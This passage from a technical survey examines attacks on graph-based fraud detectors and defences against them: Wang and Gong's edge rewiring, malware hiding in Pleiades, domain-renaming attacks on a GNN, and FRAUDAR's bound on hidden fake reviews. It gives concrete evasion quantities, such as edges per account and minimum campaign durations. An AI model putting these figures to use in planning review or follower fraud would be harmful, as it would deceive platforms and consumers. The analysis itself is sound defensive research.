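Here $\mathbf{q}$ lists the prior scores, which are positive for known fraudsters, negative for known honest nodes and zero for all other nodes. The matrix $A$ has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, $W$ holds the edge weights, and $\odot$ multiplies $A$ and $W$ entry by entry. The final scores $\mathbf{p}$ appear on both sides because each node's score depends on its neighbours' scores. The detector starts from $\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{q}$, applies the right-hand side repeatedly and labels a node honest if its score ends below zero.

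Take priors of ±0.5 and a weight of 0.1 on every edge. An unlabelled node with two known fraudsters as neighbours scores, after one round,

$$0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = +0.10$$

and the detector flags it. If the node also acquires three known honest neighbours, its score becomes

$$0.10 - 3 \times (0.1 \times 0.5) = -0.05$$

and it passes, although both incriminating links are still there. The toy GNN that reviewer A escaped took a mean, so honest neighbours diluted the bad ones. Linearised belief propagation takes a sum, but honest nodes have negative scores and so they subtract.

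Later rounds can reverse the result. Suppose each of the two fraudsters has six other known fraudsters as neighbours. After one round their scores have risen from 0.5 to 0.8, so in the second round the node scores 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1.5) = +0.01, and the detector flags it again. Further rounds bring the score to about +0.02. If each of the three honest neighbours also had five known honest neighbours, their scores would be −0.75 after one round, and the node would pass with −0.065 in the second. The value of a new edge therefore depends on the other neighbours of the node it leads to.

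An honest neighbour without a label lowers the node's score much less than a labelled one. It starts at zero and contributes nothing in the first round. If its own connections later give it a score of −0.05, it takes only 0.005 off the node's score, and the offender would need more than 20 such neighbours to offset the two fraudsters. Prior evidence against the node itself, of the kind SpEagle uses, also increases the number of honest neighbours needed. With a prior of +0.2, the offender would need seven known honest neighbours instead of three.

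(Real detectors need smaller weights. If every node has $d$ neighbours, the scores settle only when the weight is below $1/d$, because otherwise each round amplifies the last. Wang and Gong's detector used 0.01.)

### What it takes to get an honest neighbour

The difficulty of adding three honest neighbours depends on what an edge records. In Wang and Gong's Twitter graph, an edge means that two accounts follow each other. An offender can follow anyone, but gains an edge to an honest account only if its user follows back or the offender takes over the account. Many users evidently follow back, since 18 million of the graph's 265 million edges already joined fraudulent and honest accounts.

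In Polonium's graph, malware gains an honest neighbour by getting onto a computer with a good reputation. A malware author who can do that at will has already succeeded at what the detector is supposed to prevent. Linking to popular software is harder still in AESOP. To link to a program found on a million computers, the malware would have to be on more than half a million of them, though a rarer legitimate program would require fewer. On a review site, by contrast, a paid reviewer can link to an honest product by writing one more review.

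### Twenty changed edges per account

The attacker in Wang and Gong's main experiments owns many fraudulent nodes and wants 100 of them, the targets, to pass as honest as cheaply as possible:

$$\min_{B} \sum_{u<v} B_{uv}\,C_{uv} \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_u < 0 \text{ for every target } u \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_v B_{uv} \le K$$

$B_{uv}$ is 1 if the attacker adds or deletes the edge between $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{uv}$ is the cost of that change. The attacker can change at most $K$ edges at any one node, where $K$ is usually 20. There are too many combinations of changes to find the best one exactly, so Wang and Gong approximate it.

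Wang and Gong describe the attacker's knowledge by whether the attacker has each of three things: the detector's parameters (the size of the priors and the edge weight), its labelled training nodes, and the complete graph. They also compare three cost models. Every change costs 1 in the equal model and a random amount between 1 and 10 in the uniform model. The categorical model comes closest to real conditions. In it, a link between two of the attacker's own nodes costs 1, a link to one of 100 hijacked honest accounts costs 10, and a link to any other honest account costs 100. They stress that these costs are only illustrative.

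Three of the four test graphs have artificial fraudsters. Wang and Gong took real networks of Facebook friends, Enron email addresses and mutually trusting Epinions reviewers, and treated everyone in them as honest. They then used a copy of each network as the fraudulent half of the graph and joined the two halves with 10,000 random edges. As a result, 95% to 99% of the artificial fraudsters' links go to each other, an unusually high share. The fourth graph covers 21.3 million Twitter accounts and uses 145,183 accounts that Twitter had suspended as real positives.

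The detector missed none of the targets before the attack. The table shows the share it missed afterwards, when the targets formed a connected group and the attacker had full knowledge. "Simple rewiring" means cutting links to other fraudsters, then using any remaining changes to link to random honest nodes.

| Graph | Average degree | Simple rewiring | Optimised, equal costs | Optimised, categorical costs |
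|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 43% | 94% | 68% |
| Enron | 11 | 76% | 100% | 92% |
| Epinions | 21 | 63% | 99% | 88% |
| Twitter | 25 | 43% | 88% | 85% |

Changing edges at random achieved only 2% to 3%. Simple rewiring did far better without gradients or knowledge of the detector's parameters, which fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers do not need them. With equal costs, the optimised attack was least effective on Twitter. With categorical costs, it was least effective on Facebook, where 20 changes make less difference because the average node has 44 neighbours.

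The equal-cost results assume that connecting to an honest stranger costs the attacker no more than connecting to an accomplice. On Facebook, realistic cost differences cut the success rate from 94% to 68%. On Twitter the rate hardly moved, but the total cost rose from 1,997 to 29,800. At that total, no more than 281 of the 1,969 changes (14%) can have involved honest accounts outside the attacker's control. The attack relied mostly on the attacker's own nodes and hijacked accounts, so an offender without hijacked accounts would probably do worse. The experiments also capped the changes per node but not the total cost, so they show how many targets can escape detection when total cost is no constraint, which may be more than it would be profitable to protect.

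Keeping the graph and the edge weight secret did very little to protect the detector. On Epinions, an attacker who knew only 20% of the honest nodes and the links among them did almost as well as one who knew the whole graph. Another attacker guessed an edge weight of 0.5 when the true value was 0.01, and still got 88% of the targets past the detector. Wang and Gong ran these tests with equal costs, so it remains unclear how much an attacker with a partial view could achieve when honest links are expensive.

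The changes also worked against detectors that Wang and Gong had not designed them for. On the Facebook graph with equal costs, three other methods that spread scores along edges missed 92% to 93% of the targets. A graph convolutional network, a standard GNN, missed 54%, up from 5% before the attack. With categorical costs it still missed 45%, so this result depends less on low-cost edges. Methods that summarise each node's position in the graph as a list of numbers and then classify those numbers missed 69% to 85% with equal costs and 45% to 62% with categorical costs.

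Attacks transferred less well in the other direction. The attack that Zügner and colleagues designed for GNNs got 64% of the targets past the graph convolutional network but only 22% past linearised belief propagation. A platform that ran both kinds of detector might therefore be harder to evade, although Wang and Gong did not test the two together.

The attack also made the detector wrongly flag more honest nodes, because suspicion spread along the new links in both directions. The share of honest nodes flagged rose from 0% to 10% on Epinions (about 7,600 reviewers), from 1% to 11% on Facebook, and from 1% to 3% on Enron. Wang and Gong call the increase slight, but a platform would surely notice thousands of new false alarms, even if it could not tell at first which links had caused them. They did not test a defence, but they suggest training a second classifier to spot altered links, and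 note that a target's neighbours were slightly less likely to be linked to each other after the attack.

### Malware that hides among failed look-ups

Malware authors have much more freedom over some edges, because an infected computer can try to contact any address without anyone's consent. In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects Pleiades, a commercially deployed detector that they rebuilt for their tests. Some malware finds its controller by generating a long list of domain names each day and trying them until one responds. Most of the names do not exist, and computers with the same infection look up the same ones. Pleiades builds a graph linking computers to the non-existent names they looked up, and groups names that the same computers tried. A second stage identifies the malware family from the spelling of the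 names in each group.

The data came from twelve days of traffic at a large telecommunications company in December 2016, with an average of 262,000 computers and 1.8 million non-existent names a day. In the first simulated attack, infected computers also looked up innocent-looking names in the same pattern as the malware's real ones, so that Pleiades put both in one group. The attack increased the number of groups Pleiades mislabelled from one of 267 to all of them. The attacker knew how Pleiades worked but saw only the infected computers' traffic, and attackers with more data had little advantage.

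Extra failed look-ups could make an infected computer stand out. But 91% of the infected computers were already in the top 5% for failed look-ups, and their rank barely changed. The other 9% rose from about the 70th percentile to the 89th on average.

The second attack removed some of the links, so that infected computers had fewer names in common and their group was too small to show up in Pleiades' compressed version of the graph. Chen and colleagues tried this with ten infected computers and 618 names. About 75% of the possible ways of removing links worked, so even an attacker who could not test the result was likely to succeed. Hiding was easier in larger networks. The attacker loses redundancy, however, because each computer has fewer ways to reach its controller.

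Both attacks had partial remedies. Chen and colleagues retrained the second stage on groups that contained planted names, and it then mislabelled only about 7% of groups even when the attacker planted twice as many names. But retraining protects only against the kind of noise in the training data, and it raised the false alarm rate for most malware families, in one case from 0.32% to 1.64%. Against thinning, the defender can keep more detail in the compressed graph. To hide, the attacker then had to give up 79% of the links between infected computers and names, compared with none at the original setting.

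Chen and colleagues also found a real case that resembles the first attack, in which a malware family called Pykspa looks up two sets of generated names along with a list of harmless domains. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to avoid or obstruct detection. It might also help the malware detect that an analyst is watching, or make it more expensive for the authorities to take over all the real names. The researchers describe the evasion attempts they saw as unsuccessful and still at an early stage.

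### Malicious domains and a graph neural network

Criminals also need working domains, for instance to host phishing pages or control malware. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph whose nodes are about 478,000 domains, the internet addresses they point to and the computers that look them up. Domains are also linked directly if they share a parent domain or have similar names. A GNN learns from the 35,317 domains with known labels and classifies the rest.

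The simulated attacker owns 100 domains and can change their names and the addresses they point to. In this black-box attack, the attacker sends the detector 600 queries and trains a substitute model on the outputs. Nazzal and colleagues had no record of a real criminal's domains, so they used two stand-ins. One was a set of harmless domains they registered themselves, of which the detector flagged 29.6 out of 100 on average. The other was a sample of connected domains already known to be malicious, of which it flagged 93.3. The table gives the attack success rates.

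| What the attacker changed | Newly registered domains | Known malicious domains |
|---|---|---|
| Links to internet addresses | 53% | 60% |
| Links between similar names | 68% | 62% |
| Links through a shared parent domain | 74% | 67% |
| Features of the name, such as its length | 80% | 77% |

Changing both features and links raised the best results to 92% for the registered domains and about 82% for the known malicious ones. Links to internet addresses were the least useful because the attacker had only a limited number of addresses to choose from.

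The success rates don't count domains that the detector flagged only after the attack. Changing name features cleared about 24 of the 30 registered domains that had been flagged, but it also caused the detector to flag 9 that had previously passed, so the total fell only to 15. The number of known malicious domains flagged fell much further, from 93 to 23.

Links between accomplices can also hinder the attacker. Nazzal and colleagues applied an older attack to connected domains, one at a time. It succeeded more than 80% of the time when they altered a single domain, but the rate dropped as they altered more. A change that helped one domain could raise its neighbour's score. Their own method avoids much of this by accounting for each change's effect on both domains.

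Renaming is more restricted in practice than in the simulation. Phishing links and installed malware that use the old name stop working unless the offender keeps that name too, and offenders can create new names only under parent domains they control. The attack is therefore more realistic for domains not yet in use.

Nazzal and colleagues tested two defences, and neither helped much. An outlier detector that flagged 100 of 4,000 domains caught 2 of the 100 altered ones, no more than expected by chance. Deleting links between dissimilar nodes weakened the attacks on links more than those on name features, but both still generally succeeded. Nazzal and colleagues suggest combining the look-up records with other information, because offenders have access to those records too.

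## Dense groups of accounts, and how much fraud can stay hidden

A business that sells fake reviews or followers earns more from an account if it can use that account for many customers. If 50 accounts all review the same 100 products, the graph gains 5,000 edges among only 150 nodes. Unrelated people rarely review so many of the same products, so the accounts and products form a dense block, which is two sets of nodes with far more edges between them than similar sets elsewhere in the graph.

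Guilt by association works poorly when a new group appears and every member looks unremarkable. A detector can still measure the group's density without knowing any offenders. Offenders can't lower that density by cutting links to known fraudsters, the tactic of Wang and Gong's simulated attackers, because the edges that make the group dense are the service that customers paid for.

Hired accounts also often act at the same times, since sellers promise prompt delivery. Facebook's *CopyCatch* (2013) looks for this lockstep pattern using only the links between users and pages and when those links appeared. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) applied the same algorithm to GitHub, where programmers publish software and star projects they like. It looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project got stars from at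 least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. An account can skip some of the projects and still fit the pattern.

The pattern matched 4.93 million of the 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. By January 2025, 82% of the projects in these groups had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Such a large gap would be hard to explain if the pattern mostly captured honest users, though deletion doesn't prove fraud. He and colleagues also searched for accounts that gave one star and then went quiet. Together the two searches found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign.

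### Peeling away the least suspicious nodes

Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, describe FRAUDAR, a density detector with a proven limit on how much fraud it can miss. It scores any set $S$ of accounts and products by its average suspiciousness:

$$g(S) = \frac{f(S)}{|S|}, \qquad f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\text{edges } ij \text{ inside } S} c_{ij}$$

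Here $a_i$ is any prior suspicion about node $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. With no priors and a weight of 1 on every edge, $g(S)$ is the number of edges inside the set divided by the number of nodes. Without the division, the whole graph would always score highest. If the score were instead the share of possible edges that are present, a single review would score 100%.

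Suppose the three paid reviewers A, B and C have each reviewed a kettle, a heater and a fan, while D has reviewed a lamp and E a toaster. The graph has 11 edges and 10 nodes, so it scores 11/10 = 1.1. FRAUDAR removes the node with the least total weight, recalculates the score, and repeats until no nodes are left. It then returns the set that had the highest score at any step. Here it first removes D, the lamp, E and the toaster, which leaves 9 edges and 6 nodes and raises the score to 9/6 = 1.5. Removing A would lower the score to 6/5 = 1.2, so FRAUDAR returns the three paid reviewers and the three products they reviewed.

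On a large graph this greedy method may miss the best set, but the set it returns always scores at least half as much. If the best set scores $g^*$, each of its members must have edges worth at least $g^*$ inside the set, because removing a member with less would raise the average. Just before FRAUDAR removes the first of these members, the whole set is still there, so that member has a weight of at least $g^*$. It is also the lightest node left, so every other remaining node has at least that weight. Adding up these weights counts each edge twice, once at each end, so the average suspiciousness of the remaining nodes is at least $g^*/2$. FRAUDAR returns either this set of nodes or a better one.

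The guarantee concerns the score, but a platform also has to decide what to do with the block. *EnsemFDet* (2019) points out that FRAUDAR treats every node in the block as fraudulent and can't determine how many fraudulent groups there are. Speed also matters, because fraud continues until the detector runs. *Spade* (2022) updates this kind of peeling as new edges arrive instead of starting again, and its experiments suggest this could prevent up to 88% of fraudulent activity.

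### Why extra reviews don't hide the block

A evaded the toy GNN by reviewing the lamp and the toaster. Those reviews don't help against FRAUDAR, because the block of paid reviewers and customers still has 9 edges and 6 nodes. Its score stays at 1.5, and the peeling ends with the same six nodes.

Equal weights have another problem, however. Very popular products and their many honest reviewers can form the densest part of a graph. FRAUDAR therefore gives less weight to an edge if the product has many reviews:

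$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\log(d_j + c)}$$

where $d_j$ is the product's degree, $c$ is a small constant, set to 5 in the experiments, and the logarithm is natural. This weighting keeps the resistance to camouflage. When a paid reviewer reviews an honest product, the new edge lies outside the fraudulent block, so the block gains and loses nothing. The customers' products have the same number of reviews as before, so the weights inside the block don't change either.

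Weighting by the reviewer's degree would fail, because reviewers can raise their own degree. In the toy graph, both kinds of weighting give the block a score of 0.72 at first, since each reviewer and each customer's product has three reviews. If A, B and C each add 17 reviews of honest products, weighting by the reviewer's degree lowers the score to 0.47, but weighting by the product's degree leaves it at 0.72.

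The proof also covers hijacked accounts. Their genuine history acts as camouflage, so a check of each account's past may find nothing wrong. But that history consists of edges to other products, which don't make the fraudulent block any less dense.

Camouflage can still change which nodes FRAUDAR returns. The score of the fraudulent block doesn't fall, but the extra edges can raise the score of a larger set that includes honest products.

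### How many edges can stay hidden

Suppose FRAUDAR has returned a block with score $g$, and a fraudulent block with $m$ accounts and $n$ customers is somewhere in the graph. Let $\lambda$ be the minimum share of any customer's edges that are fraudulent. Hooi and colleagues assume that this share is substantial, because a customer who buys only a few reviews gains little from them. The number of fraudulent edges that can go undetected is then at most

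$$2\,(m+n)\; g\; \log\!\left(\frac{m}{\lambda} + c\right)$$

The 2 comes from FRAUDAR's guarantee that it finds a set with at least half the best score. No set in the graph can therefore score above $2g$, so the total weight inside the fraudulent block is at most $2(m+n)g$. The logarithm comes from the edge weights. A customer has at most $m$ fraudulent edges, and therefore at most $m/\lambda$ edges in all, so each fraudulent edge weighs at least $1/\log(m/\lambda + c)$. Dividing the total weight by this minimum gives the bound.

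With 50 accounts, 100 customers, $\lambda = 0.5$, $c = 5$ and an assumed $g$ of 0.5, the limit is

$$2 \times 150 \times 0.5 \times \log(105) \approx 698 \text{ edges}$$

That is 14% of the 5,000 possible edges, or about seven fake reviews per customer. The limit is this high because the formula allows for as many as 100 reviews per product. If the group spreads its fake reviews evenly and they make up at least half of every product's reviews, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 380, or fewer than four per customer.

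Fraud can still go undetected if FRAUDAR returns a dense group of honest people instead. Hooi and colleagues prove that the returned block contains at least one fraudulent node if the densest fraudulent set scores more than twice as much as the densest honest set. If the densest honest set scores 0.5, any group in the example with more than 698 fraudulent edges meets that condition. Investigators would then have at least one correct lead, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the block contains the whole group.

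The limit depends heavily on the size of the group. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed.

| Accounts | Customers | Most edges that can stay hidden | Share of possible edges | Per account | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 81% | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | 698 | 14% | 14 | 7 |
| 500 | 100 | 4,148 | 8% | 8 | 41 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 10,369 | 2% | 21 | 10 |

Five accounts could write nearly every possible review for ten customers without exceeding the bound, but a large group can write only a small fraction of its possible reviews. In effect, the bound limits the number of reviews per account. A seller who can get ten times as many accounts can deliver about six times as many reviews to the same 100 customers.

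### Tests on Amazon, TripAdvisor and Twitter

Hooi and colleagues added 200 fraudulent accounts and 200 customers to an Amazon review graph with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They tested the attack without camouflage, with camouflage reviews of random honest products, with camouflage reviews of popular products, and with hijacked accounts. In the two tests with camouflage reviews, each fraudulent account wrote on average as many camouflage reviews as fake ones. They measured accuracy with the F score, which is 1 when a detector flags all the fraudulent accounts and no others.

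FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 against all four attacks when the fraudulent block had at least 4% of its possible edges. SpokEn, an older method, reached its best score of 0.9 only when that share was above 6% and there was no camouflage. Sparse groups were easier to catch when their accounts reviewed popular products, because those reviews were concentrated on a few products and formed a separate dense block.

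The size of the attack made the test easier. A 4% block contains 1,600 fake reviews, or two for every three of the about 2,400 honest reviews in the graph. A real platform would hope to notice a campaign long before it reached that size.

For a TripAdvisor graph with about 90,000 reviews, Hooi and colleagues calculated that a group of 50 accounts with between 100 and 1,000 customers would have to keep its density below 2% to stay hidden. With 100 customers, that means fewer than 100 fake reviews, or less than one per customer. Of the four graphs they compared, Amazon's had the loosest limit. A graph of Wikipedia votes had a tighter limit even though it is denser overall, because the limit depends mainly on the densest honest block.

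The largest test used a Twitter graph from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR returned 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between them. To check the result, Hooi and colleagues sampled 125 accounts from each side and mixed them with two control groups of 100 accounts that FRAUDAR had not flagged, one chosen at random and the other matched to the flagged accounts by number of followers. The labellers did not know which group an account came from. They looked for links to scams or malware, robotic behaviour, and deletion or suspension by Twitter, and did not use the follower graph.

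They judged 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of the matched controls and 12% of the random ones. Among flagged accounts whose tweets were still visible, 62% of the followers and 42% of the followed accounts had advertised one of two services that sell followers, compared with almost none of the controls.

This is good evidence that the block contained organised fraud. It also shows the risk of treating every account in a block as fraudulent, since the labellers found no sign of fraud in 43% of the followers, though some of those may have been fraudsters whose profiles looked normal. The check can't measure how much fraud FRAUDAR missed elsewhere on Twitter, and the people who built a block with 68% of its possible links made little effort to hide.

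### Honest people with the same interests

The bound is proportional to $g$, so twice as much fraud can stay hidden if an honest community is twice as dense. Enthusiasts naturally form dense communities. In *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes*, Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos built an artificial graph with a fraudulent block of 500 accounts and 500 products and a denser honest community. FRAUDAR returned 1,120 accounts and 1,472 products, so at least 620 of the flagged accounts were honest.

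HoloScope compares a suspected group of accounts with everybody else. It treats a product as more suspicious if few people outside the group have reviewed it, because products in an honest community usually have many other reviewers. HoloScope can also use sudden bursts and drops in activity, and differences between the group's ratings and other people's.

Liu and colleagues tested HoloScope on BeerAdvocate, a beer review site with a dense core of enthusiasts. They added 200 fake reviews to each of 200 beers and varied the number of accounts that wrote them. The best rival methods that used only the graph, including FRAUDAR, were highly accurate only when the fraudster used at most about 250 accounts. HoloScope stayed highly accurate with up to 1,600 accounts using the graph alone, and with up to 6,000 when it also used times and ratings. To hide the same 40,000 reviews from HoloScope with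 times and ratings, the fraudster would need about 24 times as many accounts as with the rival methods.

Using times also forces the fraudster to work slowly. Suppose activity on a product normally rises by at most $S_1$ reviews per period in each period, and falls by at most $S_2$. The fastest inconspicuous campaign then rises steadily to a peak and declines again. To fit in $N$ reviews, it needs at least

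$$\sqrt{\frac{2N\,\Delta t\,(S_1 + S_2)}{S_1 S_2}}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a period. If daily reviews can rise or fall by one each day, 200 fake reviews take at least 28 days. Because of the square root, 800 reviews need only twice as long. Some sellers of Facebook likes already seem to avoid acting in step, according to *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), so the limit makes their service slower without ruling it out.

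HoloScope also found more suspicious accounts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, flagging 3,781 that the network had since deleted, compared with 1,963 for the best rival method. But Liu and colleagues checked only accounts that at least one of the methods had flagged, so the comparison leaves out any fraud that every method missed.

### Spreading the work over more accounts

*FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) argues that fraudsters can evade FRAUDAR more easily by spreading their reviews over more accounts than by using camouflage. In the paper's example, 100 accounts each review 30 of 50 customers' products, which gives 20 edges per node before weighting. If 200 accounts share the same 3,000 reviews, the figure falls to 12. In the paper's tests on Amazon data, FRAUDAR's accuracy dropped sharply as each account served fewer customers, even without camouflage.

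They also cite a Weibo campaign in which three million accounts followed 20 customers, with a density of only 3.3 in a million. That figure is misleading because, by the definition that fits their other example, it counts every pair of nodes, including pairs of followers who had no reason to be linked. It corresponds to about 30 million follows, roughly half of all possible links to the 20 customers.

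Ban and colleagues address this by comparing the customers with each other. They link products by similarity, which is the number of reviewers two products share divided by the number of people who reviewed either. Paid reviewers can't lower this similarity by reviewing honest products. Doubling the number of accounts in the example cuts the average similarity between customers from 0.51 to 0.25, still far above the near-zero value for unrelated products. When each account served only a tenth of the customers, FraudTrap still had an F score of 0.97.

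Sellers of fake followers differ in how widely they spread the work across accounts. Shah, Lamba and colleagues (2017), in *The Many Faces of Link Fraud*, bought followers for two test accounts from each of eight services that sell Twitter followers. Two services sent almost the same followers both times. Two others sent sets of about 1,350 followers that overlapped by only 2.4%, which suggests pools of more than 55,000 accounts if each set was a random draw.

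A large pool of accounts doesn't hide a seller who has many customers. If such a pool served 1,000 customers with 1,350 followers each, the block would contain only 2.4% of its possible links, but each account would follow about 24 customers. With the values of $g$ and $\lambda$ assumed earlier, FRAUDAR's limit would be about 12 per account. To stay within it, the seller would have to serve half as many customers or double the pool.

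Small campaigns are harder to catch with any of these methods. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014), in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, proved this for spectral detectors, which summarise a graph by its few strongest patterns and miss any campaign weaker than those. If each of $c$ customers buys $s$ followers, the campaign's strength is $\sqrt{cs}$ when the same accounts serve everyone, and about $s\sqrt{c/f}$ when the seller spreads the work over $f$ accounts. Using ten times as many accounts therefore reduces the strength to about a third.

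Other detectors set explicit minimum sizes. He et al. ignored projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars because sellers usually offer at least 50. A seller of smaller packages could stay below that threshold, but lowering it would flag more honest projects.

### Customers with many genuine reviews

A business with thousands of genuine reviews may buy a few dozen more, perhaps to make a recent complaint less visible. Then $\lambda$ is tiny and the condition behind the bound fails. Assuming a smaller $\lambda$ raises the limit only slowly, though, because $\lambda$ appears only inside the logarithm. In the example, lowering it fiftyfold, from 0.5 to 0.01, raises the limit from 698 edges to 1,278, which is less than double.

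Hooi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In one test, honest users also reviewed the customers' products, at half the density of the fraudulent block. Honest users outnumbered fraudulent ones ten to one, so each customer had about five genuine reviews for every fake one. FRAUDAR performed about as well as it did without the genuine reviews.

On GitHub, He and colleagues had to decide which projects had bought their stars. They found that many very popular projects had a small number of fake stars, and inferred that fake accounts had given them as camouflage. They therefore counted a project as a buyer only if suspected fakes made up over 10% of its stars overall and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. Of 26,254 projects, 18,617 met these criteria. The rule protects innocent projects, but it also misses popular projects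 that buy a modest number of stars, because they look the same as projects that fake accounts starred as camouflage.

### An attack aimed at density

Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, used Yelp reviews to simulate attacks on five detectors, including FRAUDAR. Each detector removed the most suspicious 1% of reviews. The researchers judged each attack by how much the surviving fake reviews would raise the estimated revenue of the businesses that bought them. Reviews from established accounts (those with more than ten reviews) counted for more.

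For each new review, one attack chose the established accounts in the least dense surroundings. Its effect against FRAUDAR was 4.90, about the same as against the other four detectors. But choosing established accounts at random also had an effect of 4.90, so the attacker gained nothing from knowing how FRAUDAR works. Two attacks designed for other kinds of detector had effects of only 1.42 and 3.07 against FRAUDAR, compared with about 4.9 against the other four.

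New accounts that each posted one review created no dense block, but their effect was only 0.58 because the revenue estimate gives little weight to newcomers. This gap in density detection would be more serious on a platform that counts every review equally.

Dou and colleagues responded by combining the five detectors and training the combination against a changing mixture of attacks. The combined detector did better than any single detector on two of the three Yelp datasets. On the third, FRAUDAR alone did better, because more of the attackers' accounts had over 100 reviews and formed large dense blocks.

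## Camouflage against learned detectors of fake reviews

FRAUDAR looks for density and needs no examples of fraud. A GNN learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up any pattern of features and links that separates known fake reviews from honest ones. An offender can respond by imitating the features and links of honest reviews. The labels may also be wrong.

Most research on these detectors uses the YelpChi dataset, which links reviews that share an author, a product and month, or a product and rating. *Mitigating Message Imbalance* reports exactly twice as many links of each type as Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) do in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, so it must have counted every link twice. The average review shares its product and month with about 25 others.

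### Labels from Yelp's own filter

Nobody knows for certain which YelpChi reviews are fake. Yelp's automatic filter moves doubtful reviews from a business's main page to a separate page that readers can reach through a link. According to Stony Brook University's *Dataset Information*, researchers treat the filtered reviews as fake and the rest as genuine, which means 13.23% of the original collection is labeled fake. The graph version has fewer reviews, and 14.5% of them are labeled fake. In its description of a related dataset, the university calls the labels "near" ground truth and says the filter has proved accurate but isn't perfect.

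Yelp's method for filtering reviews is a trade secret. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues tried to infer it from the reviews that Yelp filtered. PhocusWire's *How one user review site filters out dodgy content* reports that Yelp displays only reviews from "established users" and keeps refining the filter, so the visible reviews can change from one day to the next. McGee's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* reports an admission that the filter misses some fake reviews and hides some honest ones.

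YelpChi labels a review as fake if Yelp filtered it, so a detector can score well by reproducing Yelp's decisions, right or wrong. Suppose a fifth of the filtered reviews are honest. A perfect detector of fake reviews would then appear to miss a fifth of the fakes, and would score lower than one that copied Yelp's mistakes. Fake reviews that fooled Yelp are labeled honest, so anyone who studies camouflage in this dataset can identify only the attempts that Yelp caught.

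Yelp's filter may also make one relation look more informative than it is. Dou and colleagues found that 90% of a fake review's same-author neighbours were also fake, compared with 5% in each of the other two relations. But if Yelp judges the reviewer as well as the review, as PhocusWire's account suggests, it will tend to filter all of an author's reviews together, whether or not they are all fake.

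Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Spotting Fake Reviews via Collective Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that large collections of reviews have no reliable labels. Positive-unlabelled learning treats the reviews that passed a filter as undecided instead of honest. Most GNNs in this line of research treat the reviews Yelp filtered out as fake and the ones it passed as honest.

The second standard benchmark, Amazon, has even less direct labels. Dou and colleagues count a reviewer of musical instruments as fraudulent if less than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as honest if more than 80% were. A reviewer can fall below 20% by being careless, without being paid for reviews. The graph links two reviewers if they reviewed the same product, wrote very similar text, or gave the same star rating within a week. The last rule links the average reviewer to about 600 of the 11,944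 in the graph, and most of these neighbours are presumably unrelated to each other.

### What averaging does to a fake review

Dou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of camouflage. Feature camouflage changes the review or reviewer itself. Spammers may adjust their posting behaviour, insert special characters to confuse text filters, or generate the text with a language model. Relation camouflage changes its neighbours in the graph, as when a paid reviewer also posts ordinary reviews or connects to reputable users.

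Both weaken what a GNN gets from averaging. Let $s$ be the difference between the average fake review and the average honest review on some feature. As before, let $a$ be the share of a fake review's neighbours that are fake, and $b$ the same share for an honest review. If the neighbours are typical of their class, the two neighbourhood averages differ by

$$\big(a f + (1-a) h\big) - \big(b f + (1-b) h\big) = (a-b)\,s$$

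where $f$ and $h$ are the average fake and honest values, so $s = f - h$. In YelpChi, $a$ is 0.195 and $b$ is 0.133, so the neighbourhood averages keep only about 6% of the original difference. Feature camouflage shrinks $s$ and relation camouflage shrinks $a$. Because the two factors multiply, halving both of them leaves a quarter of the signal.

The same-rating relation links all five-star reviews of one hotel to each other. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages each review's features with those of its neighbours, so it computes the same average for all of these reviews. Using that relation alone, it cannot tell a fake five-star review from an honest one of the same hotel, even if the person who wrote the fake made no attempt to hide. GraphSAGE, another standard GNN, loses less information because it keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average.

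### How CARE-GNN chooses neighbours

Dou and colleagues proposed CARE-GNN ("camouflage-resistant GNN"), which averages only over neighbours that resemble the node. It first trains a small classifier to predict each node's label from its own features. The distance between two nodes is the difference between the classifier's predictions for them. For each relation, CARE-GNN ranks a node's neighbours by this distance and discards the most distant.

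CARE-GNN starts by keeping half of a node's neighbours and adjusts this share during training. It keeps slightly more neighbours in the next round if those kept for fraudulent nodes were on average no further away than in the previous round, and slightly fewer otherwise. It stops adjusting the share when the share only moves back and forth. In each round, it averages the neighbours it kept within each relation and adds the results to the node's own features, giving more weight to relations in which it kept more neighbours.

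The toy review graph shows when this works. Reviewer A has two accomplices, with values of 0.9 and 0.7, and two honest neighbours, both with 0.1. If A's own value is 0.54, averaging it with the mean of all four neighbours gives A a score of 0.495, just under the cut-off of 0.5. If the platform keeps only the half of the neighbours most similar to A, it keeps the accomplices, and A's score rises to 0.67.

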